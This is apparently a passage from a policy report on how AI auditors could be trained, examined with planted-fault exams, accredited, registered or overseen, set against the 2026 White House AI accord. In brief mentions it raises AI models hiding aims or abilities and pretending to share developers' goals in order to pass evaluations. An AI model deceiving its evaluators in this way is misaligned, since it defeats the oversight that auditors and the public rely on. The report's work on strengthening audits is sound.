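This design matches how skills are spread across people better than a single credential does. A buyer could see that a team has a cybersecurity endorsement but nobody qualified in biosecurity. Aerospace already has specific training for auditors. Davis and colleagues note that third-party auditors under American aviation certification must complete a course on the industry's quality management standard.

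The recommendation lists the subjects but does not specify how to test them. An endorsement in alignment could mean that someone has detected a hidden aim in a model, or only that they have answered questions about hidden aims. The organisers would also have to recruit the first examiners from the few people who already do this work, some of whom would presumably want the endorsement themselves. An accredited organisation might present its best people for accreditation and send others to do the audit, unless its accreditation depends on who does the audit.

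### Whether training changes what auditors find

The best evidence comes from factory audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) covers 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 suppliers in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. One large auditing company carried out the audits, mostly for brands that bought from the factories. Its auditors looked for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits, and reported an average of 6.5 per audit.

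The researchers compared audits of the same factory by different teams, allowing for factors such as the year, the size of the team and how often auditors had visited before. Teams reported 0.14 more violations on average for each extra course their most highly trained member had taken in practical audit skills, such as how to detect a manipulated payroll. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses rather than two would therefore report about one more violation.

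Other qualifications made less difference. Teams with a member who held a graduate degree did not report significantly more violations, nor did teams with more training in the rules of a particular certification scheme. More experienced auditors reported more violations, though each extra year added less. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), the researchers' summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, highlights the contrast between audit-specific training and higher education.

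Training also had a modest effect compared with who paid for the audit. Auditors reported 0.6 fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer paid. By these estimates, about four extra courses would make up the difference.

The study was observational, so the auditors who took more courses may already have been more diligent. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, and further statistical checks found no sign that assignments had biased the results. Nobody knew the true number of violations, so a team that reported one more may have found a real problem or may have judged a doubtful case more strictly. As an example of how badly such audits can fail, the study cites a 2012 fire at a factory in Pakistan that killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits. Auditors had certified the factory's working conditions only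 weeks before.

For AI, the results favour courses that teach how to find particular faults over courses that mainly explain a standard. They are weaker evidence against the EU Code's preference for researchers, because years of research may be essential for judging whether a model is hiding an ability, even though a master's degree may not help a factory auditor spot a locked exit. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* suggests training with simulated failures and examples of audits, which is closer to the courses that seemed to help in factories.

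No comparable study of an AI audit credential seems to exist. Exam providers could run one by having auditors with and without the credential examine the same systems, without telling them which faults the systems contain.

### A practical exam with planted faults

Researchers have planted faults in models to measure what auditors find, and an examiner could test candidates the same way. Suppose an exam contains 20 small AI systems, each with one planted fault. One might be a customer-service agent that reveals other people's addresses, and another a hiring tool whose impact ratios come from invented data. A candidate who finds 14 of the 20 faults scores 70%.

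That score has a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%, so the candidate might find fewer than half of such faults in the long run, or more than four fifths. If the pass mark is 70%, a candidate who finds only 60% of such faults in the long run has a good chance of passing.

| Planted faults | 95% interval for a score of 70% | Chance that a candidate who finds 60% of faults in the long run passes |
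|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48–85% | 25% |
| 50 | 56–81% | 10% |
| 100 | 60–78% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 63–76% | 0.2% |

Retakes make a short exam much easier to pass. If each attempt used 20 new faults and candidates had four attempts, as ISACA allows for its own exam, the weaker candidate would have a 68% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.75⁴). An exam would need about 80 faults to measure a detection rate near 70% to within ten percentage points, and about 320 to measure it to within five.

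The exam also needs systems without faults, since a candidate could otherwise score 100% by reporting a fault every time. Twenty fault-free systems would give only a rough idea of how often a candidate raises false alarms. Someone who wrongly flags two of them has an estimated false-alarm rate of 10%, with a confidence interval from about 3% to 30%.

These calculations assume that a candidate's results on different faults are independent. To save time, an examiner might put five faults in each of four larger systems. A candidate who never thinks to examine an agent's tools could then miss several faults at once. If the correlation between results within a system were 0.3, the 20 faults would give about as much information as nine independent ones.

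Some faults also matter much more than others. Missing the address leak is worse than missing an outdated date in a policy document, so an examiner might require candidates to find every critical fault. With five critical faults, a candidate with a 50% chance of finding each would pass only 3% of the time, but a very good auditor with a 90% chance of finding each would still pass only 59% of the time. A fairer exam would include more critical faults and allow one or two misses.

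Testing a candidate on 100 faulty systems and 100 sound ones, at an hour each, would take 25 eight-hour days, while ISACA's exam takes two and a half hours. Certifiers could shorten the cases or spread them over an auditor's first few years of work. They should also let candidates use the software they would have in a real audit, including AI tools, because clients need to know how well auditors work with those tools.

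Testing whether a credential works would be easier than measuring one person's ability precisely. Suppose 50 holders of a credential and 50 similar auditors without it each examine 20 faulty systems, and the holders find 70% of the faults while the others find 60%. The margin of error on that ten-percentage-point difference would be about six points, even if individual detection rates typically varied by ten points around each group's average. The study would take about 2,000 hours of auditors' time, plus more to examine sound systems and measure false alarms. The result would apply only to the kinds of faults the researchers planted.

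## Who should decide who is qualified to audit

An exam with planted faults could show which auditors find the most, but someone would still need the authority to disqualify those who fail. Nobody has that authority over auditors of the American companies that build the most capable AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies promised to have outsiders assess their safety controls, but they can choose any outsiders they like.

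### What the accord requires

The accord describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outsider checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the clause on outsiders, which commits each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who must assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.

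The words "or evaluator" give companies a wide choice of assessor. An organisation that only runs tests could qualify without reading the minutes of a release meeting. The words "as intended" also let the company set the criteria. If it intends its filters to stop 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks, it could get a favourable assessment while the other 10% get through.

The accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan lists them:

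| Date | What each company promised to do by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team that monitors the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

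The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor could help write the standards in January, but it would then be judging its own advice, which ISO's rules forbid certification bodies from doing. The audits also have no deadline, so a company that hires an auditor this month could receive the first report in 2029 and still have kept its promise.

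Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Desai points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls and agree on a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules on who can do them, but the wording of the accord shows that the criticism is correct.

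Two of the companies already have outside evaluators. Anthropic cited the accord when it named METR, SecureBio and Accenture in October, and it was in early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic calls its partners evaluators, and it is unclear whether they will also count as the "external auditor" due by 31 December. OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two others. The other four companies do not seem to have announced any appointments.

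### Leaving the choice to the companies

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more approving. It calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered.

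Supporters of self-regulation can argue that nobody yet knows what makes a good auditor of frontier AI. If a government had written a list of qualifications in 2023, it might have asked for skill in testing chatbots. By 2026, METR was investigating what AI agents could do inside the companies that built them, and it needed no licence to start. Companies can also move quickly, as Anthropic did when it gave METR access about a month after promising stronger outside assessment.

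Lawsuits may also influence which auditors companies choose. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that expects to defend itself in court has a reason to hire an auditor whom a judge would respect, but also a reason to hire one who will avoid writing anything that claimants could use against it.

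The main weakness of this approach is that people who rely on an audit usually can't judge the auditor. A retailer choosing between two developers' models might see two favourable reports from firms it has never heard of. Suppose a careful audit costs $1 million, a careless one costs $300,000, and customers give both reports the same weight. A developer that only wants to reassure customers will save $700,000 by choosing the careless auditor. Over time, careful auditors will lose business or become less careful.

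Evaluators have proposed conditions of their own. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They say an AI company should not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on their findings. They also want each company to use several evaluation organisations and let them explain where they disagree with each other and the company's staff.

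Anthropic's conditions are similar. It wants evaluators who understand how tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. The evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

The difference could matter for Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture is large enough to do a lot of business with Anthropic without depending on it, so it could meet Anthropic's condition on financial dependence but fail the Forum's condition on other significant business. Anthropic currently decides which condition applies.

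### Relying on private accreditation

Desai suggests accreditation, where appropriate, as a further check on an auditor's competence and impartiality. Bodies such as ANAB and UKAS already accredit the firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, and a buyer can look up whether a firm is accredited. Without waiting for Congress, the six companies could promise to hire only accredited auditors.

However, an accreditation body needs a standard to check against, and no detailed standard exists for audits of frontier developers. Writing one and putting it into use takes time. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, and 21 months later UKAS was still working towards its first accreditations for it. The White House accord gave companies about three months to find an auditor.

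Accreditation also suits settled methods better than new ones. A testing laboratory normally gets accreditation for particular kinds of test, after showing that it can perform them reliably. Evaluators of frontier models have to invent new tests as the models improve. If METR had to prove each new method to an accreditation body before using it, the model might be out of date before the test was ready. The body could instead assess how METR develops and checks its methods, but it would need assessors who understood the work, and such assessors are as scarce as the evaluators.

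Accreditation bodies collect fees from the firms they check, so they face a milder version of the conflict of interest that auditors have with their clients. AIUC has a further conflict because it accredits auditors against a standard it wrote.

Even a strict accreditation body has limited power. A firm that loses its accreditation can usually keep working for clients who don't ask for accreditation, including developers looking for a lenient auditor.

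### A register of professionals

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered three options: certifying or registering individual auditors, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms that sell audits. It favoured starting with individual auditors, largely because the standards needed for the other two options were still immature.

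This reasoning is sound but incomplete. Auditors can learn to plan tests, weigh evidence and refuse conflicted work before anyone agrees on how many errors an AI agent should be allowed to make. They can also apply those skills to next year's models, when an accredited method might already be out of date.

A register would also make it harder for auditors to escape a bad reputation. If an auditor approved the retailer's applicant-screening tool after inventing the test data, a disciplinary panel could remove the auditor from the register, and the next client could find out by searching for the auditor's name.

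The department planned to bring together a consortium that would start with a voluntary code of ethics, then move to a skills framework, to prepare for later certification or registration. It also announced an £11 million fund for new ways to assure AI. No British register of AI auditors seems to have opened since. Accreditation has moved faster, at least for ISO/IEC 42001, even though the department thought it premature for the field as a whole.

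A voluntary register may not cover the worst auditors, because they need not join. The law forbids doctors from practising after they lose their registration, but an AI auditor struck off a voluntary register could keep working. A register would also give readers little information about the audit firm. The firm may give a good auditor too few days for the job, or a manager may soften the report. The register would still list the auditor as qualified, and readers might blame the auditor for the firm's decision.

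### An overseer that can stop an auditor from working

Brundage and colleagues propose an overseer for frontier AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. An accounting firm must register with the board before auditing a company listed in the United States. Each year the board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. It can fine a firm, revoke its registration or bar an accountant from auditing listed companies. Most of the board's funding comes from fees on listed companies and brokers, so it does not need to win clients.

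American accountants had previously relied on checking one another. In January 2002, about a month after Enron went bankrupt, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, published a favourable peer review by Deloitte that had not covered the Enron audit. An overseer with its own inspectors could have chosen to examine that audit.

A public overseer could also know things that private auditors do not. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence that no company can replicate. An overseer with access to both could tell whether an auditor's tests for biological risks reflected real threats, while an accreditation body without security clearance could only check that the auditor had followed a sensible procedure.

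Official inspection can find bad audits but does not prevent all of them. In 2023, after two decades of oversight, the PCAOB's inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits inspected. The inspectors choose many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

An overseer for AI would also have to recruit from the small group of people it oversees. The PCAOB had trouble with this when KPMG hired some of its former staff. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and used them to improve the files before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. If an AI overseer's inspectors hoped to work for METR or Accenture one day, they might hesitate to criticise either.

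The power to ban an auditor is also hard to use when few auditors exist. Arthur Andersen's collapse after Enron left four large accounting firms, and regulators have had reason to worry about losing another. In frontier AI, METR already works with several of the main developers. An overseer that suspended METR for a serious mistake might leave those developers without a comparable evaluator for months. The overseer would need lesser penalties, such as fining the auditor or having a second team repeat its work.

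### How American bills treat evaluators

Choosing a strong overseer would take legislation, and Congress is not close to passing any. Duball reports that Trump opposes a federal law and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that technical progress has "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier House report on AI.

Anthropic has been circulating its own AI safety bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

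Without a licence requirement, the few organisations that can examine frontier models could start work at once, rather than wait for an agency to write an exam. But under this draft a lenient evaluator could do a great deal of damage. If its report missed a serious danger, the government might lack the evidence it needed to persuade a court.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. If the final version prevented states from setting rules for evaluators, and Congress set none, the companies would keep the choice they have under the accord.

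Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Under such a law, evaluators' qualifications would matter much more than they do now, because a mistake could delay a safe model for months or let a dangerous training run go ahead.

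OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law includes third-party audits too. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, objects that the blueprint's most important requirements, including audits, depend on earlier steps that the blueprint does not mention. The objection applies to any law that requires audits. If Congress required them starting in January without first deciding who could do them, companies would hire whoever was available.

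States have taken different approaches:

- California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not make them use any.
- Illinois will require yearly independent audits of the largest developers from 2028, so it has about a year to settle any questions about who may do them.
- A Californian proposal, Assembly Bill 1405, would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by those enrolled.
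- Another Californian proposal, Senate Bill 813, would have let the state recognise private organisations that verify the safety of AI.

Neither of the two Californian proposals became law in 2025. Enrolment under Assembly Bill 1405 would have been closer to registration than licensing, because auditors would not have had to pass an exam. The bill would at least have given rejected job applicants somewhere to complain about the auditor of a screening tool.

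Senate Bill 813 was more ambitious. As first introduced, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private verifiers and revoke the designation of any that failed to do their job. A developer with a verifier's certificate could have used it as a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by its AI. This would have given developers a good reason to submit to verification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient verifier. The attorney general would have had to detect that leniency, ideally before someone was harmed and lost a lawsuit against a certified developer.

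Credit rating agencies show that official recognition can make an evaluator's opinions more important without making them more accurate. American regulators began to recognise particular agencies in 1975, and many investors had to rely on their ratings. By the end of 2002, mergers had left only three recognised agencies. Bond issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed.

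### Too strict or too lenient

A strict entry rule keeps out weak auditors but can leave too few to do the work. Suppose 30 auditors apply to examine frontier models. Ten are strong and each find 80% of serious faults on average, while the other 20 each find 60%. An overseer gives each auditor a practical exam with 20 planted faults.

| Pass mark | Strong auditors who pass, of 10 | Weaker auditors who pass, of 20 |
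|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.1 |

These are averages. At a pass mark of 70%, about a third of those who pass are weaker auditors. At 90%, almost none are, but only two auditors are left to serve the six companies in the accord. Each would have three clients, and the companies could not change auditors regularly. The overseer would also hesitate to ban either of them.

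A longer exam eases this problem more than a higher pass mark does. With 100 faults and a pass mark of 70%, nearly all ten strong auditors would pass, along with an average of only 0.5 weaker ones. This exam would cost more, but the overseer would face less of a trade-off between the quality and number of auditors.

Until such an exam exists, an overseer might admit weaker auditors and require two for each audit. If each finds 60% of faults and their misses are independent, together they find 84% (1 − 0.4²), slightly more than one strong auditor. But two auditors with the same training and tools tend to miss the same faults. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, they find only 72%. They do better than the strong auditor only when the correlation is below about 0.17. An overseer would therefore need to pair auditors with different methods, such as a security firm and a team that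 studies models' internal workings. Two auditors will also raise more false alarms than one.

The right rule depends partly on how much harm a bad audit could do. For the retailer's customer-service agent, a weak auditor may be better than none, as long as the report accurately states what the auditor tested. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, a false assurance could be worse than no audit, because the developer might relax its safeguards. An overseer could set low requirements for auditors of systems like the retailer's agent and high requirements for auditors of the more dangerous models.

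### When incumbents write the entry rules

Mascellino reports that the six companies in the accord have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. They know more about frontier models than almost anyone else, so leaving them out would be foolish. But if they also decide who counts as a qualified auditor, they may choose criteria that fit the auditors they already like.

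Large developers could also choose rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford. Desai warns that assurance could become too expensive for smaller developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most basic audit of a frontier developer costs $300,000 to $600,000. That would be 6% to 12% of revenue for a start-up with $5 million in revenue, but less than 0.01% for a company with $10 billion. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Large developers may well gain from costly rules, but the rules could still be necessary. An overseer can limit the damage by requiring less of companies whose models pose less risk.

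Auditors have a stake in who is allowed to audit. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality checks. Schellman, which has years of experience with accreditation, could probably meet these rules sooner than a new research group could. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would bar evaluators that do other significant business with AI companies, which would exclude many large consultancies and leave more work for specialist non-profits. Both proposals would probably improve audits, but they would also keep out some of their supporters' competitors.

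The law that created the PCAOB requires that exactly two of its five board members be current or former certified public accountants. A body that oversees AI auditors could likewise reserve some seats for people who have worked in AI or auditing and give the majority to others, including people whom faulty systems could harm.

Entry rules based on how many planted faults an auditor finds would be harder to manipulate than rules based on degrees or years of experience. A newcomer with no accreditation could pass by finding the faults, and an established firm could fail. The people who choose the faults would still have some influence over who passes. A security specialist might plant mostly security holes, while an accountant might mostly remove records, so the examiners should come from several fields.
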